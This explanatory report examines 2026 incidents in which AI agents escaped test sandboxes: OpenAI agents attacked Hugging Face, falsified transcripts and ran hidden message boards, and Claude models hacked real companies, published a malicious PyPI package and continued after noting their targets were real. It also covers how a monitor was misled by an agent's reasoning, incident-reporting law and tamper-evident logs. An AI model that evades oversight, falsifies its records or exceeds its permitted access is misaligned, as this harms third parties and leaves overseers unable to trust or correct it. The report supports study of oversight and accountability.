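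They were honest to admit this, and readers should take it seriously. It would be more likely to soften the wording or leave out an awkward detail than to produce a false number, and readers cannot tell where it happened. But the report also includes details that OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed, such as the falsified transcripts and the omission of most of the attack from its first selection. The arrangement also did not keep the investigators quiet afterwards. Within days, Cotra wrote in a personal capacity that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That judgement is unflattering to OpenAI, though it is also highly speculative.

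The terms were also better than those of an earlier review. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for dangerous purposes. METR did that review under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026 OpenAI could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers whether the removals mattered.

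The public would know much less about the agents' reasoning without the investigation. OpenAI's report quotes almost none of it, which the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes. The two reports are less useful for confirming each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's analysis, and the investigators did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. The army's inquiries into Abu Ghraib had a similar weakness.

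The agreed dates were probably the most damaging restriction. Several researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the investigators' remit didn't cover whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern. On 7 September, less than two weeks after the investigators published, Fortune reported that OpenAI agents had also run a message board on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose it.

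## Anthropic's search of its own test records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 prompted its competitor Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic regularly tests how well Claude, its family of AI models, can hack, and it had kept the transcripts of those tests. By 24 July it knew that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, at least one of them as early as April. None of the three had contacted Anthropic about the break-ins.

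### The first search

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on Thursday, 23 July, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified the three incidents. On Monday, 27 July, it notified the victims and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and that Thursday it told the public. Two of the victims had not noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, but by early September it had notified everyone affected.

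The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Six contained a break-in. In all six, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. That was wrong, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about how the test machines were set up. The instructions also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage, in four runs of a single test. It failed to get the flag from its fictional target, found a real company with almost the same name online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real, but it carried on. A second model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one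 company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Claude then used to get into the company's database. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet it could see was fake.

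### What outsiders had noticed

Other people noticed the package almost immediately, though the victims may have missed the break-ins. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, has a publication time of 11:43 UTC on 18 July, five days before Anthropic started looking. In *The recent Anthropic security incident*, the journalist Hakan (2026) reports checking PyPI's public change log, which shows that the package was created at 11:27 UTC and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna with spotting the package and warning others, whereas Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with removing it. Both accounts could be right if the systems acted on a warning.

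These outside records quickly and accurately described what the package did, but they could not show who had made it. The account that uploaded it was called "skydev-mirror-7719". For more than seven weeks, the OSV entry read like a description of ordinary criminal malware. An update on 9 September, the day Anthropic released the transcript, named Anthropic's agent as the creator.

An outsider called Boyd identified the package slightly sooner, in notes that he posted on 6 September and thought he had written about a month earlier. Hakan checked this identification against public download figures, which show 19 downloads by Python's standard installer on 18 July, close to the fifteen systems Anthropic had mentioned. But by early August Anthropic had already described the incident, so Boyd could match the package to that description. Without the July disclosure, the package would probably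 have remained anonymous malware, because only Anthropic's own transcript connected it to Claude.

Outsiders can check much less about the other break-ins. Anthropic has not named the victims, and in July it said it could not yet release those transcripts without exposing them.

### The run from January

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's planned investigation of the incidents, Anthropic found another set of tests with internet access, which its first search had missed. One of the runs, from January 2026, contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September.

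| Model | Runs | Break-in | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | January | August or early September | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | April or later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Internal research model | 1 | April or later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 18 July | 24 July | 30 July |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the omission. There were too many transcripts to read and the company wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents decide what to look for and where. The agents did not find all the tests with internet access. Anthropic probably could not have looked up a list of those tests, because until July it believed that these test machines were offline.

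The January run should have attracted attention at the time. According to Anthropic, the model accidentally made its target unreachable by assigning it another machine's network address, and realised that the task was now impossible. It tried to end the run with the command meant for that, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the test software. It tried to give up seven more times. Then it found a way onto the internet, entered a third party's machine, read a password in a file and used it to become an administrator. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

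Anthropic could have caught this run in January with a simple alert for any run in which the model tried to stop and could not. The model left the test by the same route that the internal research model later used, so anyone who had read the transcript promptly could have closed that route and probably prevented a second break-in.

After finding the January run, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

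This is reassuring, but finding the four cases again is a fairly weak test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. A stronger test would be to have someone else hide a few realistic break-ins among the transcripts and count how many the search found. The result also doesn't rule out less serious cases.

Other organisations also keep some records of Claude's behaviour. The AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on Mythos 5 and reported another incident. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model pressing a volunteer who maintained real software on the code-hosting site GitHub to accept malicious code. When he warned it, it replied that the warning was unfair. Anthropic's September assessment does not cover that incident, but the company plans to examine the transcripts.

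### How many transcripts would someone have to read?

A random sample of any ordinary size would almost certainly have missed the break-ins, though sampling is a common way to check a large set of records.

Six of the 141,006 runs contained one: four by Opus 4.7 and one each by Mythos 5 and the research model. The January run makes seven in all, but it was not in this set. The chance that a run picked at random is clean is therefore 1 − 6/141,006. For *n* picks to be all clean, that has to happen *n* times in a row, so the chance of finding at least one break-in is

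1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^*n*

For 1,000 runs, the formula gives a chance of about 4%. To have a 95% chance, a reader who never repeats a run needs to read about 55,400 runs, or 39% of the total. The formula gives a higher figure, about 70,400, because it allows a reader to pick the same run twice, which matters once the sample is a large part of the set. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 55,400 runs would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Ten minutes is not long for a run of this kind, since the published Mythos 5 transcript fills 1,022 pages.

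Even a sample this large would have only a 95% chance of including at least one of the six runs, most likely one of Opus 4.7's four. It would have a 39% chance of including the Mythos 5 run and about a 13% chance of revealing all three incidents. Finding no break-ins in a small sample would be poor evidence that there were none. If someone read 1,000 runs and found nothing, there could still be 400 bad runs among the 141,006.

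The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every break-in. If they missed half, the chance for 1,000 runs would drop to about 2%.

Random sampling works well for estimating how often something common happens, but it is a bad way to look for something this rare. It would have made more sense to read a few runs of every test. The six runs came from only three tests, and an open internet connection would probably have been visible in other runs of the same tests, including harmless ones, so a reviewer might have noticed it quickly. Checking the network logs would have been quicker still, and Anthropic accepts that both it and Irregular could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

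None of these methods finds a run that is missing from the set, so even someone who read all 141,006 transcripts without error would have learned nothing about January.

### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic ended its post by listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It said it had found them itself through a "proactive review". Its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. It also said that its most recent model had stopped once it identified the target as real.

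By September the last two points looked much weaker. Anthropic's July explanation had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought, in which Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic now conceded that the models' statements were not enough to justify its confident account of their beliefs.

Its researchers had tested the claim by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asking whether each came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model from points in the transcript, with edits to what it had just seen. More evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention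 the possibility, but no less likely to continue. It gave up its original plan only when they inserted a line stating outright that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet.

The research model may have backed off by chance. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off again only about one time in twenty.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It is cautious about whether Mythos 5 was being dishonest. That caution seems right, because some of the methods are new and the model's answers changed with the wording of the question.

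The same problem affects anyone who uses AI to read transcripts. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its existing monitors, another Claude model that reviews records afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim in the written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, it flagged about half. With the research model, however, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. It would therefore be sensible to run such a search twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

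The September assessment also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at the real company, which the July post had not mentioned. It describes a training decision that no outside record could have revealed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now says leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

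### What outside reviewers have found

No outside reviewer seems to have published findings on the four incidents. Irregular was conducting its own investigation in July, but it was hardly neutral because it had built the tests. In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. METR's list of updates up to 5 November does not include a report on the incidents. This is weak evidence that no report exists, because the list also omits METR's August report on OpenAI.

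These terms are considerably better than the six days METR had at OpenAI. How much readers learn will also depend on what Anthropic lets METR publish, which varied widely between two other reviews this autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a report that Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

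Until METR reports, the public has one transcript, the outside records of one package, and only Anthropic's account of everything else. Anthropic says that Claude, unlike the OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their transcripts, never tried to hide what it had done, but nobody independent has confirmed this yet.

### How much credit Anthropic deserves

In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido said it was encouraging that the company had reviewed its records and disclosed the results quickly, but concerning that nobody seemed to have been monitoring the tests as they ran.

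The case for giving Anthropic credit is strong. It looked for failures although no victim had complained, and published them a week after it began. It could have kept quiet with little risk, since nobody else could easily have connected them to Claude. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid bad news. It later disclosed that its first search had been incomplete and withdrew an explanation that had made the company look better. This is the best evidence among the cases considered here that an institution's own records can reveal its failures.

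Anthropic's description of the review as proactive is harder to accept. The company had the January transcript for about six months before it began any such search, and it began only because OpenAI had disclosed an attack. It then found the January run because it was preparing files for METR. Both times, Anthropic already had the evidence, and someone outside the company gave it a reason to look.

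Disclosing second was also easier, because OpenAI had already faced most of the shock and Anthropic could present its own incidents as milder. Anthropic's disclosure could still be sincere, but its conduct in July is probably a poor guide to what a company would do if it were the first to find such a problem.

One organization's disclosure can lead others to check their own records. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to conduct similar reviews, and METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

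Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The runs in the four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a slow response to an alert could have prevented most of the damage.

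## What AI developers must log and report by law

OpenAI and Anthropic had transcripts to search in July 2026 because they had chosen to keep them. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York clearly requires a developer to log what an agent does in an internal test. Existing laws there require logs from certain finished products and reports of certain serious incidents, and in most cases the developer keeps the logs and writes the reports.

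### Automatic logs in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sifting job applications, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs should help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and let the provider and its customers monitor it. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

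Article 19 requires the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, it must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, of at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If an employer runs a recruitment system on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold most of the logs and the employer only a few. A rejected applicant who complains after eight months may find that both have legally deleted their logs.

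Six months can also be too short for a developer investigating itself. Anthropic found its January break-in more than six months later, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period might have lost the transcript.

None of these logging duties applies yet. In July, the European Union adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Even after those dates, Article 12 would not cover a test like OpenAI's, because neither annex lists attacking practice software.

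### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. According to Aissist, a company that sells customer-service software, the Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates fundamental rights, or seriously damages property or the environment. Providers have between two and fifteen days to report, depending on the harm. The July amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself, so the article probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

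Article 55 is more relevant to OpenAI and Anthropic because it covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Providers must test these models, protect them against attack, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules. These duties have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the amendment left them in place.

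A voluntary Code of Practice defines "without undue delay" in days. Most leading Western developers except Meta have signed it, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Signatories have between two and fifteen days to report an incident, depending on its type. For example, they have five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

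The Code also contains the closest thing to a logging duty for agents being tested. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories must track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, including before its release. Under the Code, they must keep this documentation for at least five years. But the developer decides what is relevant, and the commitment doesn't specifically mention transcripts.

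The case of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board shows how uncertain the reporting rules are. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes about 18,000 posts over two months. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was undue delay. Nobody had shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Outside researchers discovered the posts, and OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

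### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. But the model that did most of the damage was an experimental model OpenAI had never released.

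Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and he reads the reporting duty in Article 55 as covering only models already on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, finds the same gap in the Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model", which excludes models used for research before they reach the market.

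Herbosch and Bastians (2026) take the opposite view of this incident in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is exempt just because it stays in-house.

There are several ways to argue that the Act applied:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, was already a commercial product. The exemption covers testing before release, so it is hard to see how it could cover Sol.
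- Article 55 makes providers assess risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. OpenAI was already a provider, so a badly contained test might break this duty. The reply is that the duty concerns general-purpose models as the Act defines them, which leads back to the exclusion for research.
- Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and the agents certainly reached the real world. But the Act uses this phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, whereas OpenAI intended its test to stay in a sandbox.

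The first argument is the strongest. The internal model was probably exempt, but Sol probably wasn't, and OpenAI could hardly have described Sol's part in the attack without describing the rest. It is less certain that the attack met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and property damage was limited. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better.

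Herbosch notes that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office. But if the next escape involves only unreleased models, the developer will have a good argument that it need not tell the AI Office. Küsters points out that aviation has independent accident investigators who also cover test flights. He wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents from pre-release tests.

EU data protection law has no comparable gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that the duty to report a personal data breach is the same when the attacker is an AI agent. But the organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours. In July that organisation would have been Hugging Face, if the agents reached personal data there.

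### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

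On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would get around the exemption. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

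The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it could not investigate or impose fines until August, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot punish the company for what it did in July, even though its duties under Article 55 already applied.

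### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most powerful models since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, so it did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. Both laws use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies it to the attack.

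Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. This ranges from bodily injury, for instance after a developer loses control of a model, to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The attack caused no such harm, so only the fourth category could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

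When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody had said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later found falsified transcripts, which make deception much easier to argue, although the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not a person. The exception for tests probably does not apply, since OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking.

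Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because limited damage to one company falls far short of mass casualties. However, California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause harm on that scale. The agents showed that they could carry out cyberattacks without such oversight. A regulator could reasonably decide either way, but the developer decides first, because nobody else will normally know that there is anything to report.

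The laws also require the developer to know a great deal before the duty to report begins. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, so a report under California's fifteen-day deadline would have been due by 4 August. The investigators discovered the falsified entries in mid-August, after that deadline. Arnold and Llerena object more generally that these laws require the developer to already have the information that a report is supposed to produce.

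| Rule | Applies | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | In practice from December 2027 | 2 to 15 days | National authority | No duty to publish the report |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No duty to publish the report |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 |
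| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish the report |

A California report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the developer was using the model internally. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so a request like the one the ACLU made to the Pentagon would fail. OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July came sooner than either state's deadline would have required and contained more than the minimum.

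SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The test that led to the July attack might belong in such a summary. But developers can easily comply by making few assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards, rules of this kind give companies an incentive to assess less.

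### Who can demand the raw logs

The Office of Emergency Services receives only the developer's account, and SB 53 gives the office no power to collect the transcripts behind that account. New York's office will also start from the developer's account. Arnold and Llerena think agencies need investigative powers for serious cases, because agencies often can't know what to ask until an incident has happened.

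State attorneys general can obtain more by subpoena, including original alerts and staff messages that a company would leave out of a summary. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, a few weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. The demand to preserve documents may matter just as much as the subpoena, because no state law clearly required OpenAI to keep its test transcripts.

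The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for any information it needs to check compliance, which could include transcripts. It can also evaluate the model. It can fine the provider for incomplete or misleading answers, but it still depends on the provider to find and send the material.

The July amendment gave the AI Office much stronger powers over AI systems, meaning products that a company builds on its own models. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to keep data, and fine it for each day it refuses to cooperate with an inspection. These powers do not clearly extend to an experimental model outside any product. The right to enter covers only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California.

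From December 2027, EU law will also let national authorities demand the automatic logs of high-risk systems. Regulators' right to raw logs will then be clearest for products such as recruitment software and much less certain for agents that developers are still testing.

### System cards and risk reports

Most of what the public knows about a new model's dangers comes from its developer. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities, the tests it has been through and the risks they revealed. A risk report covers a company's models more broadly and may include those it uses only internally. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks (their plans for managing risks) in 2025, but most such efforts are still voluntary.

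SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outsiders took part. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would harm security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the EU, signatories of the Code send the AI Office a fuller report on each model, which they do not have to publish in full.

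These documents describe test results, but readers rarely see the underlying transcripts. METR had the same difficulty when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report.

System cards also come late. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company may not publish a card at all for a model it never releases, such as the experimental model in the Hugging Face attack.

A company's own reports are still useful because they commit it to a version of events. Anthropic published an explanation of its break-ins in July and withdrew much of it in September, and anyone could compare the two.

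### Employees who report concerns

An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a developer has left something out. Darby relied on the detectives' promise of secrecy. Employees of AI companies now have some legal protection, but how much depends on where they work and what they report.

SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees may report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever made a report monthly updates on their response.

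These protections cover only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They might not cover an engineer who looks after the package server and notices agents leaving each other notes. Even a safety researcher would need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that the company was violating SB 53. Someone who wanted to report the 27 June alert would have had trouble showing either, because the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face. California's general whistleblower law might still protect an employee who believed the company was breaking another law.

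The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general labour law. The EU's protection is broader. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered people who report violations of the AI Act, whatever their job, and the AI Office has a channel for these reports. But the directive protects reports of violations, so an employee who wants to report a failed test may first have to work out whether the research exemption applies.

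### The case for lighter duties

The EU postponed its logging rules because companies would have had to comply before the technical standards were ready. That was a fair reason for a delay, but a much weaker one for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already store and search very large numbers of transcripts. To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a short notice while it is still dealing with an incident and a full report afterwards, and could report less urgent events periodically.

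Strict duties might also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic searched its records without any complaint from a victim, and it now faces a possible EU investigation over what it found. A competitor might conclude that it is safer not to search. Arnold and Llerena would let companies report some incidents anonymously and in aggregate, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, because without them a careless company has less to report than a careful one.

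Developers also worry about trade secrets, since a transcript can reveal how a company trains and tests its models. This is a good reason not to publish every transcript, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to confidentiality. Tax authorities and drug regulators routinely handle commercially valuable information.

Privacy is a stronger objection when the logs record what customers type. Article 19 therefore lets data protection law override its six-month minimum. Transcripts of internal tests usually contain much less personal information, so a law could require developers to keep them for years without making them store everyone's conversations. Test transcripts can still contain some personal information. In January, Anthropic's model read a person's private information during its break-in.

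Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish agents' transcripts, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. The most serious objection is security, because transcripts of hacking tests contain working attacks and sometimes passwords. Even storing transcripts privately is risky, since the secrets that agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A developer could give regulators the full transcripts first and publish edited versions once the victims had fixed their systems. Anthropic did something similar when it released the Mythos 5 transcript six weeks after disclosing the incident, but it chose which transcript to release and when.

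## Logs that show when they have been altered

A regulator that receives a transcript from an AI developer has to trust that nobody edited it after the run. Engineers have known since the 1990s how to build tamper-evident logs, which greatly reduce the need for that trust.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It has the same length whether the data is a single word or a million pages. With SHA-256, a widely used method, that length is 32 bytes, or 64 characters when written out. The same data always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Designers of these logs assume that nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

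Attaching a separate fingerprint to each log entry would achieve little. Anyone who changed an entry could compute a new fingerprint for it, and anyone who removed an entry could remove its fingerprint too. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint therefore also covers the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash program, and ‖ joins two items end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from an agreed value such as zero. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry in the log.

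### Five entries and four kinds of tampering

A toy hash simple enough to compute by hand shows how this works. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of letters in the entry and keeps the last two digits. It would be useless in practice, because two entries of the same length get the same fingerprint, but the chain behaves like a real one. In this example, it protects the log of an agent that has broken into a server.

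| Entry | Text | Letters | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start task | 9 | 7 × 0 + 9 = 9 | 09 |
| 2 | Run program | 10 | 7 × 9 + 10 = 73 | 73 |
| 3 | Log in to server B | 14 | 7 × 73 + 14 = 525 | 25 |
| 4 | Copy file | 8 | 7 × 25 + 8 = 183 | 83 |
| 5 | End task | 7 | 7 × 83 + 7 = 588 | 88 |

**One entry is changed.** To hide the login, someone replaces entry 3 with "Run program". A checker can detect this from the log alone. Repeating the calculation gives 7 × 73 + 10 = 521, so the fingerprint should be 21, but the log has 25. If the culprit also changes that fingerprint to 21, entry 4 no longer fits, because 7 × 21 + 8 = 155 gives 55 and the log has 83.

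**Someone deletes the last two entries, 4 and 5.** The remaining log ends in 25 and every calculation in it is correct, so the chain doesn't show the deletion. But an outsider who had noted that the log ended in 88 would see that part of it was missing.

**The owner rewrites the whole chain.** The owner changes entry 3 and recomputes everything after it, which gives 21, 55 and 92. The new chain is valid, and only the outsider's note of 88 shows that it is not the original.

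**An entry was false when written.** This time the software writes "Run program" while the agent is logging in to server B. The fingerprints are 09, 73, 21, 55, 92, as in the rewritten log, but now the outsider has also noted 92, so comparing fingerprints can't reveal the false entry. Nor can it reveal a login that the software never recorded. The commands that OpenAI's agents falsified in their transcripts were already false when recorded, and the army kept some prisoners off its register from the start.

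The outsider's copy also has to be recent. If the outsider last copied the fingerprint after entry 3, the owner can delete entries 4 and 5 and the log will still match the copy.

### From secure audit logs to public ones

*NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of agent runs, traces hash chains back to Haber and Stornetta, who used them to time-stamp documents. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered what happens when an intruder takes over the machine that keeps the log. The intruder could recompute all of an ordinary chain, so in their design the machine also protects each fingerprint with a secret key. As soon as it writes an entry, it hashes the key to make the next key and destroys the old one. An intruder finds only the current key and can't recover earlier ones from it, so he can't forge earlier entries.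 He can delete them, but a trusted machine elsewhere, which knows the first key, will notice the next time the two machines communicate.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that an intruder who takes over a machine can make it log anything from then on, and that cryptography can't prevent log entries from being deleted. Preventing deletion requires a physical medium, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

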